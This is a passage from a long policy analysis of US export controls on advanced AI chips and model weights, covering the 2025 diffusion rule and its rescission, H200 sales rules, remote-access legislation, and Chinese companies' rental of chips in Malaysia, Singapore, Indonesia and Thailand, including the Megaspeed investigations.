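| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.69 billion | 170,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
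| 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

These limits are cumulative totals for each date, not yearly additions. BIS set them to keep each operator about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Chips installed under these limits did not count toward the country cap, and several approved operators could work in the same country. The country cap therefore mainly limited operators that BIS had not approved.

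### What an approved operator had to do

The conditions for both authorizations filled 19 numbered paragraphs. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Outside assessors had to certify each year that the operator met the security standards the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. Operators had until January 2026 to meet the most demanding of these requirements.

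Other conditions were meant to separate the operator from China. The operator could have no ties to military or intelligence bodies in tier 3 countries, and it had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in those countries. It had to report Chinese shareholders above a low threshold, any debts to Chinese lenders and any joint ventures with Chinese companies. BIS would also look for any other source of Chinese influence over the operator. This might have included a dominant tenant, so a company that earned most of its revenue from ByteDance could have had trouble getting approved.

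The staff rules also affected visitors, because the operator could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military and had to vet former employees of Chinese companies more closely. The four engineers with the suitcases could presumably still have loaded their data, but only with an escort.

The operator had to account for its chips at each site twice a year. National applicants also had to show how they would verify that the chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, because they take longer if a chip has been moved far away.

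Customer screening was less strict than it had been in the autumn. National operators still had to list current and potential customers in their applications, and current customers in each half-yearly report, but they no longer had to describe what each customer was doing with the chips. Universal operators did not have to list customers, but they had to carry out due diligence on them and keep records for five years.

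### A Malaysian operator that wants 30,000 H100s

Take an independent Malaysian company that wanted to install 30,000 H100s in early 2025.

30,000 × 15,800 = 474 million TPP

Without approved status, the company could have received 1,700 chips a year under the small-order exception, so the full order would have taken nearly 18 years. It would have needed a license for the rest, and 474 million TPP is 60% of Malaysia's basic cap. If BIS had already licensed more than 316 million TPP (about 20,000 H100s) for other Malaysian buyers, the order would have exceeded the cap. A second operator's order of the same size would also have exceeded it unless the Malaysian government obtained the higher cap.

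As a national validated end user, the company could have installed all 30,000 at once, since the limit for the first quarter of 2025 was 40,000. It would have used none of Malaysia's cap and could have grown to 320,000 by 2027. But it could not get this status alone, because the scheme required an arrangement between the Malaysian and US governments. If a different company ran the servers, that company needed its own authorization. The landlord might also have had to give written assurances about matters under its control, such as the guards.

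The operator could therefore get the 30,000 chips by either route. An ordinary license depended on how much the operator's competitors had ordered, while approved status depended on diplomacy and on BIS's opinion of the operator's customers.

### The control on model weights

The diffusion rule also covered trained models, which no previous US export control had done. It created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Sending such weights to any country required a license, though most companies based in tier 1 could use an exception. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications if the recipient was based outside tier 1.

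To estimate the operations for a language model, BIS gave the standard formula:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For models that activate only some of their weights for each token, engineers count only the active weights when estimating training operations. DeepSeek's V3 activates 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

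The rule had two large exclusions. It did not control weights that a developer had published for anyone to download, or closed models that took less computing to train than it would take to match the best published model. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as published models improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal a model weaker than one available for free.

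The rule also covered models trained on the output of other models. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that source model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A Chinese company that trained a modest model largely on the answers of a leading American one could therefore have crossed the threshold, perhaps unknowingly, because American developers rarely disclose how many operations they use in training.

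The most important part for offshore rental was a new foreign direct product rule. BIS treated a data center as a factory, with the servers as its major components and the model weights as its product. If the servers were subject to the EAR, so were the weights, even if a Chinese company had trained them in Malaysia on its own data. Transferring a closed model to Beijing would have been an unlicensed reexport if the model was above the threshold, though this would have been hard to detect.

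### Renting to restricted customers

The diffusion rule did not ban renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, though press reports have described it that way. BIS did not redefine rental as an export or withdraw its 2009 letter, and the rule did not require a license simply because a tenant was Chinese.

The rule did restrict one kind of rental, in which a customer uses the servers to train a model covered by 4E091. Buyers using the tier 1 exemption had to certify that they would not provide access for such training to any company based outside tier 1 without BIS's permission. Approved operators accepted a similar condition. Both restrictions covered Indian start-ups as well as ByteDance. BIS said explicitly that approved operators were not prohibited from renting out servers for inference, and that it would restrict this only if it also did so for data centers in the United States.

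| Operator | Smaller training runs and inference for a Chinese tenant | Training a closed model above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan, using the tier 1 exemption | Allowed | Needed BIS's permission |
| US company in Malaysia with universal approval | Allowed | Needed BIS's permission |
| Malaysian company with national approval | Allowed, unless BIS added a condition | Needed BIS's permission |
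| Malaysian company with an ordinary license or small orders | Allowed, unless a license condition forbade it | No general ban on the rental, but taking the weights to China needed a license |

The prohibitions on weapons-related and other end uses still applied in every case. It is unclear how BIS would have treated a tenant that planned to publish its model, since the weights would not yet be public during training.

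The rule's indirect effects could have been larger. Independent operators in Southeast Asia would have had far fewer chips to rent to anyone, and those seeking national approval would have had to show BIS their customer lists. BIS could impose extra requirements on national operators, including a limit on Chinese customers like the one it had suggested in 2024, but it had promised not to do this to universal operators. A Chinese company seeking to rent chips in Malaysia might therefore have found it easier to rent from an American operator, if one was willing.

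The effect of the training restriction depended on the size of the cluster. In a well-run training job, chips might achieve 40% of their peak speed. At that rate, the roughly 300 servers in the hard-drive case, with eight H100s each, would have needed more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s could reach it in about five weeks. The restriction would not have affected most of the offshore training known in early 2025, but it would have covered the closed models that a company like ByteDance might want to train on a cluster the size of Aolani's.

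The rule would also have allowed Tencent's reported use of 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider. If the chips were in Japan, no country cap applied, and Tencent could have used them for anything except training a closed model above the threshold.

### Objections and replies

John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, criticized the rule on the day it came out. He said the government had rushed out a major change days before a new president took office, without meaningful input from industry. BIS had skipped the usual consultation, as the law allows for export controls, and invited comments afterward. The docket in the Federal Register (2025) showed 67 comments by mid-May, when BIS was already abandoning the rule. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reports that the Biden administration said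 it had consulted the incoming team. In February the law firm still thought the rule had support in both parties.

Nvidia's argument that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers was weak. The worldwide license requirement covered the most powerful gaming cards, but BIS extended an existing exception so that exporters could send them without a license to any country outside tier 3, unless the customer was based in tier 3.

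US allies objected to being placed in tier 2. The rule put ten members of the European Union in tier 1 and the other 17 in tier 2, although they share a single market. Moving a server from Germany to Poland could therefore have required a US license. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Based on the tier lists, 19 of NATO's 32 members were in tier 2, including Poland and Portugal.

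BIS said a tier 1 country needed government measures against diversion and an AI industry likely to advance interests it shared with Washington, but it did not explain how any particular country had met or failed these criteria. I think BIS's weakest answer was to the objection that Poland shouldn't be treated like Malaysia. Defenders could point out that Polish buyers could still get chips under tier 2, since a university would rarely need more than 1,700 a year and a large operator could apply for approval, but that doesn't justify putting the two countries in the same tier.

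The industry mainly argued that quotas would push buyers toward Chinese chips. Neuffer warned of losing strategic markets to competitors, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in February 2025 that countries unsure of getting enough American chips would look to China. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, replied that Chinese manufacturers could not make enough advanced chips for their own market, let alone for export.

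Production figures supported Heim's view, at least in the short run. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly or entirely for Chinese customers. Even if all of them were 910Cs, at roughly 12,500 TPP each, they would total 2.5 billion TPP, which is about three basic country caps, or half of what a single national operator could have installed by 2027.

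Smith's argument is stronger over a longer period. A government choosing a supplier for the next decade would care less about Huawei's output in 2025 than about whether Washington might change the country's quota, and BIS had published no figures beyond 2027. Defenders of the rule could partly answer this by pointing to the national authorization, which offered a trustworthy operator far more chips than it was likely to need. But a tier 2 government would still have to ask Washington's permission to build a large data center, which neither Malaysia nor India had needed to do before.

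## The rescission of May 2025 and the rules that remained

Neither government had to ask for permission under the diffusion rule, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Over the next eighteen months, BIS adopted several partial measures and the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access, but Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in Malaysia throughout that period.

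### The announcement

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The diplomatic objection was the most specific, and Poland's treatment showed that it had some merit. BIS offered no figures to support the other two. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries around the world" while keeping it from adversaries. None of the stated reasons for the rescission concerned Chinese tenants in foreign data centers.

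BIS announced the rescission in a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation, so the diffusion rule stayed in the EAR until BIS formally removed it in November 2026. In the meantime, a supplier that sent 5,000 H100s to an independent Malaysian operator broke the written rule but could rely on BIS's promise not to enforce it.

BIS initially planned to publish the replacement within four to six weeks, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, which would have meant by late June 2025. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", the new name for the diffusion rulemaking, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal regulation. The formal rescission came almost nine months later. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear whether the promise of non-enforcement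 also covered parts of the diffusion rule that had restated earlier BIS guidance.

### Training for military and weapons uses

On the day of the announcement, BIS (2025) also issued a policy statement on the use of advanced chips to train AI models. It called the statement an update to its previous advisory opinions, which presumably included the 2009 letter on cloud computing. The statement contains three examples of activities that might need a license:

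- A supplier sends advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- Someone transfers chips that a cloud provider already has, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training. The servers need not leave the building.
- A US person provides support or services, knowing that these may assist such training.

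All three of BIS's examples apply only if the person also knows that the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or help with weapons of mass destruction. Without that condition, they would cover most of the offshore training described so far, including ByteDance's. The EAR already restricted exports and services for those purposes. Its definition of a military-intelligence user is fairly narrow, covering the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of a country's armed forces but not every company that sells to the army.

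Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 300 servers and tells the distributor that a Chinese company will use them to train a video generator. The distributor needs no license because it has no reason to expect a weapons or military-intelligence use. It would need one if it learned that the company was working for a Chinese army intelligence unit.

A commercial developer whose model the army might later adopt is a harder case. A general suspicion that any Chinese model could reach the army hardly counts as knowledge about a particular one, so the distributor would need some evidence about the specific tenant or model. The guidance therefore did not stop ordinary commercial rental, even when everyone in the supply chain knew the tenant was Chinese.

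BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" these military or weapons uses, even if nobody had violated the EAR. Companies on the list cannot get US goods unless BIS grants a license. "Could support" is a much looser standard than knowing what a model will be used for. A&O Shearman noted that BIS had expressly mentioned non-US cloud providers, while its earlier rules and guidance had referred only to US ones. A Malaysian operator could therefore sign a lawful lease with a Chinese tenant and still risk losing its supply of chips.

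### Warning signs and checks for exporters

A second document from the same day, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is mainly about smuggling and lists eleven warning signs for companies that sell advanced chips. Several concern buyers that may be fronts, such as a customer with almost no online presence, a delivery address at a law office, or a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers it has ordered. Other signs are that a customer never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began, or that its orders have grown sharply since.

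The last warning sign applied directly to offshore rental. BIS told exporters to be suspicious if a cloud provider could not affirm that its users were headquartered outside China. It also suggested asking such providers for a written statement that they were not giving companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to advanced chips for training. The suggested wording has no exception for civilian models, so an operator with ByteDance as a training customer could not honestly have signed it. BIS added that a buyer's unwillingness to sign might itself be a warning sign.

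Aolani would have raised at least two of these flags. Its investors set it up in late 2023, so it could not have received chips before October 2022, and it could not say that it had no Chinese users. But a flag does not by itself forbid a sale. The exporter must ask questions, and if the answers described a commercial lease and showed no sign of a prohibited use, it could ship the servers.

According to A&O Shearman, skipping the suggested checks was not a violation in itself either, but BIS could treat it as deliberately avoiding the facts. That mattered only if there was a prohibited use to discover. If an exporter never asked about a tenant, and the tenant used the servers to train a shopping assistant, the sale was still lawful.

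BIS also recommended extra scrutiny of data centers able to run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power roughly 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, not counting cooling. The 300 servers in the hard-drive case would need only about 3 megawatts. BIS's November 2026 threshold is about 760 H100s, less than a tenth of the 8,000 chips that 10 megawatts can power.

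### H200 sales to China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its controls on selling chips to China itself. Until then it had applied a presumption of denial to the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so it qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, and Nvidia's B200 is far above the limit.

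The exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay orders from American customers, and a US laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. Sales of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the exporter had sold for use in the United States. For every 100,000 H200s Nvidia sold at home, it could send up to 50,000 to China. That is as much computing power as the diffusion rule's basic cap would have allowed Malaysia over three years.

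The buyer also had to describe how it would keep military users, weapons programs and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely. The exporter had to give BIS a list of intended cloud users that were located in, or had a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries. Cloud providers that received the chips could not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the license did not name, unless BIS agreed.

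These conditions were much stricter than anything that applied to independent operators in Malaysia. BIS could learn who was using an H200 in Beijing over a network, but had no such list for a B200 in Johor. The rule also left the headquarters test unchanged, which produced an odd set of options for a Chinese company in early 2026:

| How the company gets to use the chips | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
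| Buys them from the United States for use in China | License, case-by-case review | License, presumption of denial |
| Has them delivered to its own subsidiary in Malaysia | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| Rents them from an independent Malaysian operator | No license | No license |

The company was therefore more likely to get permission to own an H200 in Beijing than in Kuala Lumpur, although US officials could have inspected the chip more easily in Kuala Lumpur. It could use the much faster B200 only by renting.

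*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes cloud access as the easiest option for companies that cannot buy the chips. The institute also doubts that BIS can audit compliance with the H200 conditions once the chips are in China. If that is right, the list of remote users was mostly useful before delivery, when BIS could still refuse the license.

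### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, three days before the H200 rule loosened export controls, the House passed a bill to expand them. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the law that gives BIS most of its powers over exports. It would let BIS require licenses and impose penalties for remote access, meaning a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection.

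The bill would not ban offshore rental by itself. BIS would have to write a rule specifying which chips, customers and uses needed a license. Scott Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, still expects significant disruption for cloud companies, because for nearly twenty years they have built their compliance systems on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export.

Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, sponsored the bill. Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsored the Senate version. Despite this bipartisan support, the legislation stalled. In mid-2026, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) still listed the House bill's arrival in the Senate on 13 January as its last action, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) listed the Senate version as in the Banking Committee, where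 it had been since December 2025. The Senate had passed neither bill by August. Both will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The headquarters test after the rescission

The confusion over the headquarters test came from how BIS drafted the diffusion rule. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the test was originally in a section on end users and covered chips in both categories, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. In January 2025 BIS moved the part on the more powerful ".a" chips into another section, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement. Four months later BIS promised not to enforce that requirement outside destinations already subject to controls. An exporter could reasonably ask whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could now buy H100s without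 a license.

BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it could not. The test predated the diffusion rule, so the promise did not cover it. Because the test for the weaker ".b" chips had never moved, the alternative reading would have had the odd result of requiring a license to send those chips to the Singapore subsidiary but not to send it H100s. Still, BIS left the question unanswered for more than a year while billions of dollars' worth of chips went to Southeast Asia.

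BIS softened the guidance for companies that already had the chips. "Until further notice", "bona fide" data-center operators could keep using and servicing them if their activities otherwise complied with the EAR. The guidance did not excuse suppliers that had shipped without a license, and BIS pointed to its procedure for reporting one's own violations. It also did not address tenants.

### The review of August 2026

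In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began to review how Chinese AI companies used Nvidia chips abroad. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the staff were compiling one list of countries with black markets that moved chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely.

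It was unusual for enforcement officials to compile the second list, because remote use was generally legal. The accusation against Moonshot did not establish whether the company had rented lawfully supplied chips or used illegally supplied ones. The Next Web took Kimi K3 as proof that Chinese companies could get access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips by completely legal means. The official had alleged the opposite, and neither gave evidence of where Moonshot had trained the model.

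The same report describes how Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating for possible diversion of chips. According to documents that Bloomberg reviewed, Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company, which belonged to a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owned. As with the Kuala Lumpur company in the hard-drive case, the customer hid its identity even though the rental needed no license. Neither Alibaba nor Megaspeed commented.

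By then the Commerce Department had shelved several draft rules, including one that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of diversion. The Next Web wrote that closing the rental gap might require a new law, but three months later BIS acted on the gap without one.

### Renting compared with selling

Supporters of leaving rental open argue that Chinese companies will look for computing power somewhere. If they rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the United States can still cut off their access, American companies keep the business, and Chinese demand does not go to Huawei. Critics reply that the Chinese companies will take the trained models back to China whatever happens to the chips.

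Washington has more control over chips in Malaysia than over chips in China. It can stop new servers and spare parts from reaching an operator there, put the operator on the Entity List, or press the Malaysian government to act. But officials have to know whom to cut off, and before November 2026 no general rule required operators to report their tenants. Officials also have to act quickly, because a cluster like the one Aolani planned could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. It could have finished fifteen such runs in the 555 days between the announcement of May 2025 and the start of the remote access rule.

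A cutoff cannot recover those models, but it can stop a developer from using rented chips to train the next one. Leading models go out of date quickly, so a Chinese developer that lost its rented chips would soon fall behind unless it found others. A developer that had bought the same chips could go on training for years. Renting is therefore safer for the United States than selling, as long as officials are willing to use the cutoff and nobody has moved the servers to China first.

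The commercial case for offshore leasing holds mainly for Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips. In the known deals, the rental income goes to operators such as Aolani and Indosat, so American cloud companies gain little. Even Nvidia gains only if it could not have sold the same chips to somebody else. In January 2026, BIS made H200 exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, so it evidently thought shortages were possible. It required nothing similar for chips going to Malaysia. When chips are scarce, an offshore lease mostly changes who gets them. Nvidia's warning that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next" exaggerates what a limit on Chinese tenants would do, although Chinese customers drive much of the demand behind Southeast Asia's data-center boom.

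Chinese companies shut out of Malaysia probably could not have switched to Huawei's chips in 2025, because Huawei's production was limited. Foreign operators also had a legal reason to avoid those chips. In its third guidance document of May 2025, BIS said that Chinese companies had probably developed or made their advanced chips in violation of US rules, so anyone who used them, in any country, risked penalties.

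In the long run, the premise depends on whether access to Nvidia chips makes China less determined to build its own. The Institute for Security and Technology found that H200 sales did not appear to have that effect. Beijing can approve imports selectively, or require companies to buy domestic chips as a condition of approval. If selling chips to China does not slow the move to domestic ones, renting them abroad probably won't either. Rental may still keep Chinese engineers writing software for Nvidia's hardware, which would make a later switch more expensive. But Alibaba and ByteDance already use Chinese chips to serve domestic users, so they have to support both Nvidia and Chinese hardware anyway.

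The strength of the critics' reply depends on the purpose of the controls. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers from training leading models, the reply is close to decisive, because a model trained in Johor is as useful to its owner as one trained in Beijing. Renting chips abroad undermines the controls less if the aim is to limit the computing power inside China. A developer can take the model's weights home on a portable drive, but running the model for millions of people, or for an army, takes many chips, and the rented ones are still in Malaysia.

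The case for renting as a substitute for selling also weakened in January 2026, when BIS let Chinese companies apply to buy H200s for their data centers at home while they rented B200s abroad. Nothing in the argument required BIS to leave the tenants anonymous, either. A government that wants to keep rented chips within its reach has good reason to ask who is using them. BIS asked this about H200s in China but not about faster chips in Malaysia.

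## Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as hosts

Chinese companies rented those faster chips in Malaysia partly because Singapore had run short of land and electricity. Singapore was already Southeast Asia's main data-center hub when its government stopped approving new sites in 2019. It resumed approvals in 2022, but limited them and set strict efficiency standards. Developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, where land was cheap and the grid had spare power. Signals between Singapore and Johor take about a millisecond, so a company could keep its staff, bankers and contracts in Singapore and its servers in Johor. Batam, an Indonesian island about 20 kilometres from Singapore, offers much the same advantages.

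Chinese developers also entered these markets. DayOne, which depends heavily on one Chinese tenant, began as the overseas business of GDS, a Chinese data-center company that kept a stake after the two separated. The headquarters test applied to whoever received the chips, so a landlord with Chinese shareholders could lease a data hall to an independent chip owner without triggering it.

Until November 2026, few companies needed government permission to ship AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. None of the four was in a US group of countries of concern, and Malaysia required no permit to import the chips. An independent operator could therefore bring 10,000 H100s into Johor without approval from the US or Malaysian government. On 19 November 2026, BIS began to require a license for shipments to all four countries and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Companies with a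 US headquarters or parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

Singapore's role in the trade is largely billing. Fortune reported in March 2025 that customers billed in Singapore generated about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, while shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1–2%. A large gap is normal for a financial center, but it makes sales figures a poor guide to where the chips are.

### Megawatts and tenants

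No public count shows how much of the region's capacity Chinese tenants use, and available figures mostly describe single projects. The Malaysian bank RHB estimated in June 2026 that a 389-acre site at Port Dickson could hold 500–700 megawatts, according to Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm*. Microsoft bought about 370 acres in Johor between 2023 and 2025. RHB considered Malaysia's big building contractors fairly safe from the US restrictions because they worked mainly for large non-Chinese cloud companies. It saw more risk for subcontractors that install power and cooling systems for Chinese clients.

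RHB was judging construction companies' order books, which don't reliably show who rents the finished halls. A single developer can also be very different from the rest, as DayOne is. Chinese demand seems to be concentrated in certain developers and neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips), while American cloud companies account for much of the other construction.

Indonesia has less data center capacity in operation. Soeriaatmadja's *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) places the country's Nvidia-linked data centers mainly in West Java and Batam, with much of the capacity still being planned or built. DayOne and the Australian start-up Firmus plan a 360-megawatt campus in Batam for up to 170,000 chips, starting in 2027. A West Java venture between Indosat and the Arsari Group was due to begin assembling 140 to 150 chips in December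 2026. Thailand has no comparable public figures on Chinese tenants, although a White House official said Moonshot had remotely used Nvidia chips located there.

### The hosts' own laws

Malaysia tightened its rules within a few months in 2025. In March its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship". In June, when Fortune reported on the Chinese engineers' hard drives, the trade ministry still described Nvidia servers as uncontrolled goods. A month later it began to require permits.

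A company needs a permit to export or re-export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or to ship them through the country. The rule rests on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets the trade ministry control sensitive goods even if they are not on its published list. In November 2026 the ministry said that imports still needed no permit, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Giving customs false information about the chips is a separate offence.

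The ministry also said that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In practice, the permit rule comes close to doing so, since it singles out American chips. But Malaysian officials decide whether to issue the permit, and Malaysian courts handle violations.

Singapore takes the same position on foreign controls. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act largely follows multilateral lists, so it does not automatically cover a chip that only the United States controls. Prosecutors have instead used fraud law. On 27 February 2025 they charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would end up with the servers, in deals worth about $390 million. By July 2026 they had charged four people and four companies, as the Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) reports in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*. The charges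 include fraud by false representation, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years for each offence.

Prosecutors in a fraud case of this kind need evidence that the buyer lied to the supplier, but they do not have to prove that the chips reached China. Much of the evidence of the lie may be in the files of an American supplier.

Indonesia has relied on customs rules and general trade law rather than a comprehensive statute on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Thailand has had such a statute since 2019, but wrote it to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Neither country appears to have a permit rule like Malaysia's for AI chips.

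| Country | Rules on moving AI chips | Known enforcement | Covers rental? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Permit to export, re-export, transship or transit since July 2025; none to import | Ministry and customs checking one importer's possible re-exports | No |
| Singapore | Customs declarations, fraud law and a strategic goods act | Charges against four people and four companies | No |
| Indonesia | Customs and general trade rules | A police search at the FBI's request | Apparently not |
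| Thailand | 2019 act on goods usable for weapons of mass destruction | None known | Apparently not |

These laws cover goods that cross a border and what people declare about them. An operator in Johor needs a Malaysian permit to send a server to Shenzhen, but not to keep the server in Johor and give a company in Shenzhen a password. US law did not stop this kind of remote access either until November 2026, as Garekar notes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026).

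Fraud law could still apply to a rental indirectly. Suppose an operator in Singapore has already signed a Chinese company as a tenant but assures its supplier that no Chinese company will use the servers. That assurance might be unlawful even though the lease itself would be lawful in Singapore.

### Who controlled Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Authorities in the United States, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia have investigated it or its affiliates, mainly to find out whether its chips went on to China. It also rented chips to Chinese companies, which was legally different from sending chips to China.

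A Chinese gaming group set up Megaspeed in Singapore in September 2015 under the name 7Road International. In March 2023, five months after the first US chip controls took effect, the group sold it to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, controlled the buyer, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online. The company was then renamed Megaspeed. In November 2023, Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, became its owner. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) names Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as the sole director of both companies. Reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm there.

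Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's creation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Thairath Online counts the four days from the company's sale in November, which would mean Nvidia assessed Megaspeed in the same week its ownership changed.

The sale also came in the month the headquarters test took effect. BIS had published the test in October 2023, so the parties could have known that the location of Megaspeed's ultimate parent was about to matter. A Singaporean parent would keep the company outside the test, which is a possible motive for the sale.

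Corporate records list Alice Huang as a director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023. But the Ministry of Home Affairs says she was the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers when Singapore investigated it in 2025. Police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025.

Her role bears on whether Nvidia's sales were legal. Control by one Hong Kong resident might not trigger the headquarters test, but evidence that people in China ran the company would be more serious. According to an October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office, which relayed press findings, most of Megaspeed's executives were in China and its chief executive was in Shanghai. If Megaspeed's real headquarters was in China, its suppliers needed licenses from November 2023 onward, even for chips that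 never left Malaysia.

### Where the chips went

According to Thairath Online, customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The hardware amounted to about 136,000 chips, at roughly $34,000 each, and more than half were Blackwells.

Much of the hardware went to Malaysia, where Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix rented space in other companies' data centers and brought its own servers. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the servers never entered the Singapore market. Police were checking whether the servers then went somewhere else, contrary to the declarations.

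US inspectors who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024 found servers that should have been running still sealed in shipping crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. There may be an innocent explanation, since buyers often order chips before a building is ready, and Megaspeed was still constructing a large data center in Kota Tinggi, Johor, in October 2026. But chips in crates lose value while earning nothing. A $34,000 chip that depreciates evenly over five years loses almost $570 in value a month, so a company with thousands of them has a strong reason to plug them in.

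Electricity gives another way to check. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip H100 server, Megaspeed's imports would have needed at least:

(136,000 ÷ 8) × 10 kilowatts = 170 megawatts

The true figure would be higher, because Blackwells use more power than H100s. The one Speedmatrix lease with a published size, from DayOne, was for 18 megawatts, about a tenth of the estimate. Megaspeed also rented elsewhere, so the comparison does not show that the remaining chips were missing. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that a Bloomberg investigation found a gap between the capacity Megaspeed declared and the hardware it imported. Counting the chips at every site would show whether any were missing.

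Indonesia is the other main destination. Earlier in 2026, police there searched premises of the local Megaspeed company at the FBI's request. They found server racks, apparently still packed, but no chips. An unnamed senior official told Soeriaatmadja that most of the Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet.

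It is hard to believe that a private jet carried complete servers. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and a large business jet carries roughly three tonnes, so moving even half of Megaspeed's hardware would have taken more than 350 flights. Chips without servers are much lighter, and a jet could have carried a smaller number of them. The official's account also fits poorly with Malaysia's, in which Speedmatrix ran its own servers in Malaysian data centers. Both countries may have received large amounts, but the public record doesn't show how much went to each.

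Free Malaysia Today carried a Bloomberg report in November 2026 that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center with a link to Alice Huang. Investigators would need serial numbers or shipping records to connect those chips to Megaspeed.

### Alibaba's payments

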